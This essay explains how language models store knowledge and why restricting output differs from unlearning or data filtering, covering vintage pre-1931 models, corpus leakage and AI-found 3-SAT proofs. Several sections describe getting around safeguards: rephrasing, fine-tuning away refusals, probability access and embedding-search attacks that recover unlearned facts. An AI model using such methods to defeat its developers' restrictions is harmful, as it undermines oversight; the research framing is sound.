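# What an AI model knows from its training data, and why restricting it is not the same as removing what it learned

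## How a model comes to know things, and what it means to restrict or remove that knowledge

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus of trillions of words. Its knowledge of the world comes from that corpus and is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge, or at least not to reveal it, such as a person's private details or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. They can restrict a model that has the knowledge, or they can try to produce a model that lacks it. A casual user may not notice the difference, because the question goes unanswered either way. But it matters a good deal to a determined user who is willing to use many attempts, money or technical skill to get the answer.

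### From text to weights

Suppose a training corpus contains, in several wordings, an invented fact: the lighthouse at Quillan Point opened on 9 March 1874. During training the model receives the words as far as "opened on" and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow. The training program then computes a loss from the probability that went to the token actually in the text:

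loss = −ln p(next token | text so far)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If it gives the token a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and continues to the next stretch of text. After training on the sentence enough times, the model can predict the date from the opening words. Nobody can delete the date like a row in a table, because the model has no separate entry for Quillan Point, and the weights that produce this date also help to produce other dates and text about other lighthouses.

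The literature reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that models store factual associations mostly in their feedforward layers, the parts of the network that process each position in the text separately. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned and lost facts throughout pretraining. They learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in a stretch of training, and lost some that had appeared more than a thousand times. A developer who wants to keep a fact out of a model therefore cannot assume that the model won't learn it from a few mentions.

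Training comes in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the long first stage, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers and similar material. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general question answering. *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines this stage as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". A short third stage extended training to longer documents. In post-training, which shapes behaviour, the model imitates good replies, learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and earns rewards for answers that a program can check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining total. For the larger Olmo model,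 post-training took about nine days and the earlier stages took about 47.

A model therefore learns most of what it knows before post-training, the stage that teaches it how to behave. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make the strong claim that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that post-training draws them out in a form people can use. Anyone with the right access can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Studies reviewed in *The Future of Facts* found that fine-tuning adds new facts slowly and can make a model more likely to invent things.

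A model also receives text when someone uses it. This text, called the context, includes the user's question, any documents the user pastes in, and often a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that an operator places before the user's words. Context can change a reply completely, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no influence on a new conversation that doesn't include it.

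### Knowing, being able to, and saying

People tend to test what a model knows by asking it questions, which conflates three things. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them separately. A model *encodes* a fact if it can complete the fact in a passage like the one it learned from. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions. The paper's example is the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club.

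Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first, even though nobody had tried to hide them. Letting models reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not produce directly, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. Xu and Chen (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*. They prove that in a very small network, some facts stay in the weights but cannot be retrieved if fine-tuning covers too few of the kinds of relation through which pretraining stored them.

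Capability is broader than knowledge. It includes anything a model can do given some input, or after slight further training, even if it doesn't normally do it. Rathi and Radford recall the early example of GPT-2, whose developers trained it on English documents containing occasional scraps of French. In the right context, it could use basic French. Default behaviour is what a model produces when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question, and GPT-2's gave no sign of this ability. Post-training can change default behaviour a great deal while barely changing the underlying capability.

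### One fact in five models

The lighthouse date is useful here because nobody can guess it. Five models might treat it as follows.

| The model | Its reply when a user asks for the date | Is the date in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a system prompt forbidding the subject | Declines to discuss it | Yes |
| Trained to refuse | "I don't know" | Yes |
| Put through unlearning | A wrong date, or garbled text | Usually |
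| Never saw the fact | A guess, or "I don't know" | No |
| Never saw the fact, but has it in the context | 9 March 1874 | No |

The only model that gives the right answer has no trace of the date in its weights, while the three that probably do contain it appear either to lack it or to withhold it.

The system prompt is a *restriction*, meaning that it limits the model's output without changing its weights. An output filter is another. If the instruction is removed, the model can immediately give the date as well as before. Refusal training does change the weights, but it is a form of *suppression*, which stops the model from expressing the fact while leaving it easy to recover. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites studies reporting that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo such training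 at negligible cost.

The third model, which has been through unlearning, is the hard one to interpret. Unlearning covers any method that tries to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model. The obvious approach is to run training backwards on the lighthouse sentences, so that the loss on them rises. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) doubt that this deletes anything. In the experiments they review, an unlearned model's internal activity still clearly distinguished the "forgotten" items from comparable items it had never been trained on. A model that had lost the facts could not make that distinction. The unlearned model had apparently learned to respond to the subject with a bad answer. One way to test for this is to ask the lighthouse question alongside an ordinary one, because the model may then fail at both.

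Rewording a prompt can also reveal facts that a model seems to have unlearned. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, planted invented facts in small open models, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with models that had never seen those facts. Some of the unlearned models came close to the comparison models on the phrasings used in training. But on new paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than if they had never seen the facts, which means they gave the right answer about 17 times the probability.

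Further training is a stricter test of whether knowledge has been removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), one training step on a secret that had been edited out of the model was enough to restore it, while fifty steps on background text that never mentioned the secret did not. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), however, the targeted knowledge returned in most of the unlearned models even after benign retraining. The two papers used different models and unlearning methods, so it is still unclear how benign further training must be for a fact to stay hidden.

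The fourth model actually lacks the knowledge. A developer can produce such a model by data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the corpus before training starts. Rewording the question doesn't draw the knowledge out of this model, and neither does fine-tuning it on other lighthouses.

Clearing the context and asking again exposes the fifth. A test can also mislead in the other direction. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that search for a string of numbers that, when fed in where words would go, makes an unlearned model produce the missing answer. Later work found that this technique could also make a model produce answers it had never learned, because the search had put the answer into the input.

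### When knowledge counts as removed

All these probes need a baseline. A model that recovers the lighthouse date after a little training on it may have remembered the date or may have learned it quickly. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the model with a *reference model*, trained in the same way on the same data minus the material in question. Formally, unlearning aims to match the reference model's outputs. The standard used here is stricter. It counts knowledge as removed only if nobody can tell the treated model from the reference model, even after both have gone through the same further training, and as suppressed otherwise.

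Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts were still in a model without teaching it the answers to the test. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the held-out facts, retraining on the others should not have helped the model answer questions about them. For facts from pretraining, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining. They also ran the procedure on a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on four-option multiple-choice questions was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. So the retraining was not teaching the model the held-out answers, and most of the recovered knowledge had remained in the model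 after unlearning.

When Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the birthdays into a model and then unlearned them, two of their three methods kept recovery below 35%. Facts added late in training may be less deeply embedded and so easier to remove. Experiments with invented facts, such as the made-up lighthouses, are therefore clean but probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

"Cannot tell apart" also needs a tolerance, because training has some randomness in it. Yang and Yeung rebuilt their reference models and found that the loss on a single fact could shift by about 0.9 nats between builds trained on the same data. When they tried fixed thresholds, the reference model itself passed in only 1 of 45 cases, so the thresholds have to be based on the reference model's own scores.

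Unlearning can also appear successful when the model has been damaged more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained a range of unlearned models and found that some apparent resistance to relearning was general collapse. A test therefore needs questions on both the forget domain (the subject the developer wants gone) and the retain domain (what the model should still know). The reference model may also have some knowledge of the removed subject, because, as *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, the remaining data may carry information correlated with what was taken out. For example, a harbour master's letters from the spring of 1874 might reveal information about the lighthouse.

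A reference model for a large commercial system would require another pretraining run, which developers seldom pay for, so most claims about such systems rest on weaker evidence.

### What a determined user can reach

How much this matters depends on what access the user has to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access for outside evaluators into black-box (send questions and read answers), grey-box (see some of the internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box (see everything and retrain the model). The levels of access for the public are slightly different, because companies sell fine-tuning without giving customers the weights.

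A chat window gives the user the least access. The user can rephrase, persist and paste in text but can't remove the operator's instructions and filters, which still leaves a fair amount of room to get around them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the fact they wanted had never been in the model's training data, those attempts would produce only guesses.

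The next level of access is a programming interface with fine-tuning. The user typically writes the system prompt, so a restriction that relies on instructions there disappears. Some interfaces return token probabilities, which can reveal a fact that the written answer leaves out. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals and undo much unlearning. The provider keeps some control, since it can inspect the fine-tuning data or close the service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there cannot start, and from 6 January 2027 no self-serve customer will be able to create a new fine-tuning job. But Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, *Tinker*, has dropped its waiting list and lets anyone who signs up fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters.

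The third level is the weights themselves. Anybody can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. One example is Inkling, whose full weights Thinking Machines put on a public repository in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Filters and system prompts cannot restrict such a model, because users can leave them out. The developer cannot see what users do with the model and cannot take it back.

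*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) matches defences to how much access a person has to the model. Behavioural suppression works against people who only send ordinary prompts. Weakening the knowledge inside the network makes it harder for someone with partial access to recover. A model counts as having forgotten the data only if it is equivalent to one that never saw it.

A user who has the weights and can find the missing text can teach even that model the subject from scratch, so developers of open models can offer only *tamper resistance*, which is the amount of fine-tuning it takes to give a model the capability they tried to deny it. Maiwald and colleagues count a capability as recovered once the filtered model performs as well as the same model trained on all the data, and they convert the computing time this takes into dollars.

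## A language model trained only on text from before 1931

One way to get a model that lacks a fact is to train it only on text written before the fact existed. Several groups have built such models. The largest well-documented one is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

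A modern model told to answer as if the year were 1930 still has knowledge of later decades in its weights. A model trained only on old text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress", as Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a paper on Polish models trained only on text up to 1918. This holds only if the corpus contains nothing later, which has proved hard to ensure.

### The modern twin

To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a large collection of present-day web text. The twin did better on average across standard tests. The two models scored similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but the twin did clearly better on knowledge. That gap shrank by roughly half when they dropped questions that were anachronistic for 1930.

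The remaining half concerns things people could have known in 1930, so it needs another explanation. Levine and colleagues suspect the mix of subjects in the corpus and the quality of the transcription. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page had to be scanned and converted to text by software, which often garbled it. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic clean-up raised that to about 70%. A book in the corpus can therefore contain a fact that never reaches the model in readable form.

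The modern English of the tests might also have lowered talkie's scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this by rewriting 2,048 multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, all from one test, in the prose of the 1800s. Two smaller historical models gained about four points and a modern model, Qwen3-4B, lost twelve, but talkie's score hardly changed. Wording probably explains little of talkie's lower scores, at least on questions of that kind.

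The twin is not a reference model in the strict sense, because the two corpora have little text in common. Comparing the models therefore mixes the effect of the missing decades with the effects of differences in subject and scan quality.

### Surprise in bits per byte

Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable later history was under the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated a score for each:

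bits per byte = (sum of −ln p over the tokens) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The numerator is the training loss from the lighthouse example, added up over the whole description. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. Dividing by the length in bytes (in English, roughly the number of characters) makes scores comparable across descriptions of different lengths and across models that split text into different tokens. The average score rose after 1930, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

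Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025, and talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones. For a description 100 bytes long, that difference comes to about 47 bits, which makes the later description less probable by a factor of roughly 100 trillion. The score of the control, a modern model from Meta called Llama 3.1 8B, stayed comparatively flat across the same decades and declined slightly towards the present, so the later descriptions are not inherently harder to predict.

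Some of that difference comes from vocabulary. Kocur placed period words and post-1918 words in matched Polish sentences. For the largest of the Polish models, with 349 million parameters, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words than on the period words. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap. A pre-1931 model will give a low probability to a description that mentions a satellite, however well it could have guessed the events themselves.

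The curve also averages over many events, so it can't show that any particular fact is absent. A model that had learned about the founding of the United Nations would produce almost the same curve.

### Asking about events on both sides of the date

Luo and colleagues therefore put questions to talkie and several other historical models. Their own model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. The training data for GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox stops at the end of the nineteenth century, and TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

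Each question described an event, and the model had to explain it and give the year. Luo's team kept 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain, and also used Gemini to grade the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
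|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 13 billion | 1930 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
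| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The last column means little without the one before it. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled nothing from after 1875, but it also recalled almost nothing from before 1875, so its score in the last column is no evidence that its training data was free of later text.

The chat version of talkie recalls enough earlier history that its low score on later events is evidence that few of them leaked into its corpus. The 0.9% score probably still understates the leakage. If talkie recalled leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 1.7% of the later events, or 17 out of 1,025, would have to be in its corpus to produce that score. The real number could be higher, since a leaked event presumably appears in fewer documents, or lower, since some lucky guesses pass the relaxed standard.

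### Writing Python from a few examples

Vintage models can also be used to test what a model can do with material unlike anything it has read. Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, to pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt worked.

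The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, though the share they solved rose slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. The vintage model copied the function but changed a plus sign to a minus.

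Levine's team think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because the answer differed by one character from text already in the prompt, and the model could have produced it by chance in 100 attempts. The model got whatever Python it could use from the prompt, like the model that had the lighthouse date only in its context. Its training gave it an ability to continue patterns and perhaps the idea that subtraction undoes addition, which many books from before 1931 explain.

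A bigger model would show whether the slow improvement continues. It would also be a better candidate for harder tests, such as Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity. In April 2026 Levine's team were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. The same plan was still on their page in mid-September. They had apparently not released the model by early December, so there are no results from it.

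### How later text got into the corpus

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues write that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

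A casual user might not notice this. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, when talkie was asked whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its weights held some traces of the war, but it still gave the answer one would expect of 1930, so a reply that fits the period is poor evidence of what a model has read.

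The developers had tried to prevent such leaks by building a classifier that looked for anachronistic runs of words and using it to filter out whole documents. But libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a 1960 reprint of a 1925 book may carry a new preface or new footnotes. A filter that judges whole documents can easily miss a few modern lines in a long old book. Levine and colleagues found that recent text-recognition systems built on language models, though better than older software, tend to insert modern facts into the pages they transcribe.

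Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to likely sources. The model stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library data can list a journal or series under the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882 and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* in 1789, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the date filter. A third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, remains unexplained.

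The Polish corpus, which contains about 3.1 billion words in 294,369 documents, has the most detailed audit. Kocur checked 3,978 documents against the Internet Archive's records and found 13 scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

Searching for modern words can raise false alarms. "Stalin" appears as a surname in the press of 1914, and the phrase "Polish people's republic" appears in political agitation of 1905–07. Searching for later years also raises false alarms, such as a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968, or an encyclopedia's "1289" that the scanning software read as "1989".

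Despite all this, a check after training found 90 documents that were certainly from after the cutoff, mostly modern translations of older works. They made up 0.04% of the corpus, and Kocur's upper bound for later text from the same source is 0.38%. Even 0.04% of a corpus the size of talkie's would be about 100 million tokens, which could include many mentions of Roosevelt.

### Modern models in post-training

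Post-training can also introduce modern influence. A pretrained model only continues text, and the usual example conversations would teach it present-day facts and manners along with how to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues therefore took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie towards the replies that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. During this stage, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model.

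The developers concede that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. The 7-billion-parameter version, for example, wrote in listicles afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the two Claude models also passed on facts. After post-training, talkie's relaxed recall of later events rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, a difference of about six events. But its recall of events before 1931 rose proportionally more, from 8.8% to 53.3%. Post-training seems mainly to have made talkie better at producing what it had already learned from its training text, including later material that had leaked in, though the old encyclopedias may also have added some facts.

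Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training reply only if its words came from a source passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Their chat models recall much less than talkie, but they are also smaller and learned from about a fifth as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the rule. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a lighter method, in which GPT-5 nano sorts ready-made examples and the researchers keep only the "timeless" ones. Most examples qualified, since they largely concern formatting, mathematics and code.

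### Why a fact in the corpus may still be missing from the model

A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, such as the year a lighthouse opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) explains why a model has to get such facts from data. General knowledge may narrow a founding date to between 1500 and 2025. That leaves about 500 possible years, and choosing among them takes about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), which reasoning can't supply. A model whose training data lacked the date would guess it correctly about once in 500 tries.

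An event must predate the cutoff for the model to learn about it, but that doesn't guarantee the model will. Even under the relaxed standard, talkie's chat version failed on almost half of the events from before its cutoff. The corpus may have lacked some of them or contained them only as garbled scans. A model can also fail because it has limited room to store facts, because the corpus repeated a fact too rarely, or because the question reverses the order in which the corpus stated it.

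The older standard estimate of how much a model can store, from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with invented biographies, is about 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise from, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, talkie could store between 26 and 47 billion bits, or 0.10 to 0.18 bits for each token of its training text, so it could have kept at most a small part of the detail in that text.

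In the newest study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue that such figures are too low. They looked for the smallest network that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, and tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. They tested 11 sets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts. The width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each small increase in width multiplied the number of facts that would fit.

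This probably doesn't mean that a large model can store facts using almost no capacity. The networks had a single layer and a separate table with a row of numbers for every name in the data, and that table grew with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues count the table separately, and some of the information may well be stored in it.

Their networks were also trained on each fact up to 40,000 times, and no real corpus repeats an obscure event that often. In the older biography experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore treats learning as a matter of degree, and measures how recall changes with the number of times a fact appears in training. But *LMEnt* concludes that frequency alone does not determine how well a model learns a fact. The stage of training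 at which the fact first appears may also matter.

Rare facts remain hard even for current models. Li tested recall of obscure facts in 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size predicted the score well, but release date hardly mattered. Newer small models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but they aren't noticeably better at recalling rare facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise find in their literature survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that failures on infrequent facts persist as models grow.

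The largest models encode most facts that are somewhat better known, but they can't always recall them directly. Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts from Wikipedia and found that Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from little-read ones. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

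A model may also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented it, as in the example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the "reversal curse" in 2023. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, investigated the cause by training small models from scratch on invented families. Some facts appeared in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". With suitable training, the models could name A's son more than 95% of the time, although no training sentence stated that B was A's son, so they had learned how "father" and "son" relate. That question starts from A and asks for B, the same order as in the training sentence. When a question started from B and asked for A, accuracy dropped substantially.

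Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the left-to-right order in which models learn to predict text. The failure was less severe when the training data stated facts in both directions, and it did not appear in a diffusion model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a passage. The diffusion result may not hold generally, since *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persist even in models that read in both directions.

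Large commercial models still show a milder form of the problem. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had stored the link and could recognise it even when they could not produce it. Luo's team asked talkie only for the date and details of an event it was given a description of, and offered no answer choices. Their test would have missed any leaked fact that talkie could only recognise, or could recall only when given the date or details and asked for the event.

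## Proofs and inferences that no training document contained

AI models can work out mathematics that their training data did not contain. In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles that computer scientists had relied on since 1999, and nobody had published a refutation for them to learn. New mathematics is the hardest test of the simple rule, suggested by models trained on old text, that a model knows only what its training data contain.

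### What the hypothesis said

3-SAT is the puzzle of finding out whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three variables or their opposites, and it holds if at least one of the three is true. In the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d), setting a and c to true makes both clauses hold. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

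*Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the fastest known shortcut in August 2026 as taking about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), which is roughly 400 billion steps for 100 variables. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), as stated in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Under it, researchers could hope to lower the 0.386, but not below some floor greater than zero.

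The new algorithms have no such floor. Their running time is at most

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

so the constant c gives way to a quantity that shrinks as n grows. It shrinks very slowly. Leaving out the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. The hidden constant makes matters far worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's original version overtakes the best older methods only when the exponent of 2 in the number of variables reaches about two trillion. OpenAI's main algorithm simply tries every setting on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The models found out that a famous conjecture was false, but nobody can solve a real puzzle faster as a result.

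### How the model got there

According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) with no human input. The model therefore did a great deal of work between reading the problem and solving it. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result is also written in Lean 4, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

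The model is very unlikely to have read the answer. In August, the catalogue of open problems still listed the question as open, with no known way to settle it. The literature also favored the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results assumed it, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have called it plausible.

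The ingredients, on the other hand, were in print. The algorithm counts the settings that satisfy a formula, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. Roughly, it divides the clauses among K groups and gives each group a table with a 1 for every setting that makes all its clauses hold and a 0 for every other. The count is then

Z = Σ W₁ · W₂ · … · W_K

where each W is an entry from one group's table and the sum runs over all settings. A product is 1 only if every group is content with the setting. Mathematicians call such a sum a tensor network, and Anthropic cites earlier work on how fast a computer can evaluate one.

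Groups that share a variable have to agree on its value, so the sum contains equality tests. A test on two bits x and y can be rewritten as

[x = y] = ½ (1 + (−1)^x · (−1)^y)

which equals 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ. Neither term on the right compares x with y directly, so a program can handle the two bits separately. Anthropic's algorithm, as Majdoddin describes it, does something similar to many tests at once. It turns their product into a signed sum of terms, each of which is cheap to calculate in its own order, then merges the groups and repeats the procedure on the merged ones. One small version uses the eight-square identity, known since 1818, by which the product of two sums of eight squares is again a sum of eight squares. For formulas with very many clauses the algorithm first applies sparsification, a technique from the hypothesis's own early literature that breaks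 such a formula into sparser ones.

OpenAI's model took a different approach, using equally familiar techniques. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) lists them as sparsification, parity checks borrowed from error-correcting codes, and Hermite interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from its values and slopes at chosen points.

Even if both models only recombined what they had read, as people do in most proofs, they contradicted the rule that the result itself has to be in the data. The two models reached the result within weeks of each other, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available and the remaining step was mainly search.

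### How far recombination goes

In 2022 Fortnow thought the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his own informal proofs, and he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He still believes that resolving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The October algorithms don't help resolve that question. They give no new result for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

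Successes also get more attention than failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. That is still an extraordinary number of new theorems, but it is no evidence that a model can derive everything that follows from its training data.

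The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard the group expects of its staff on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Proof checkers may explain part of the difference, because they reject a bad first attempt immediately, while a model working on an open-ended research task gets no signal that its first idea was ordinary.

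### Facts that data must supply

Suppose a reader with unlimited time has data D and wants an answer Y. The conditional entropy H(Y | D) measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about Y remains given D. If Y is a contingent fact, such as a founding year that D never mentions, about 9 bits remain, and reasoning can't supply them. If Y is a theorem, H(Y | D) is zero as soon as D contains the axioms, because the reader can derive the answer.

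Answering a question can take an enormous amount of work even when no information is missing. The clauses of a 3-SAT formula, for example, determine whether a solution exists, yet a naive search through 100 variables could take 10³⁰ steps. Most questions in science and engineering require both computation and new information. Predicting how a new alloy behaves depends on known physics and new measurements.

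### Rewards as data

Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of training data, because the model writes much of the material it learns from. The developer supplies problems and a program that checks the answers. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and the checker accepts two. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting this average from its reward, so the two correct attempts score +0.875 and the other 14 score −0.125. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

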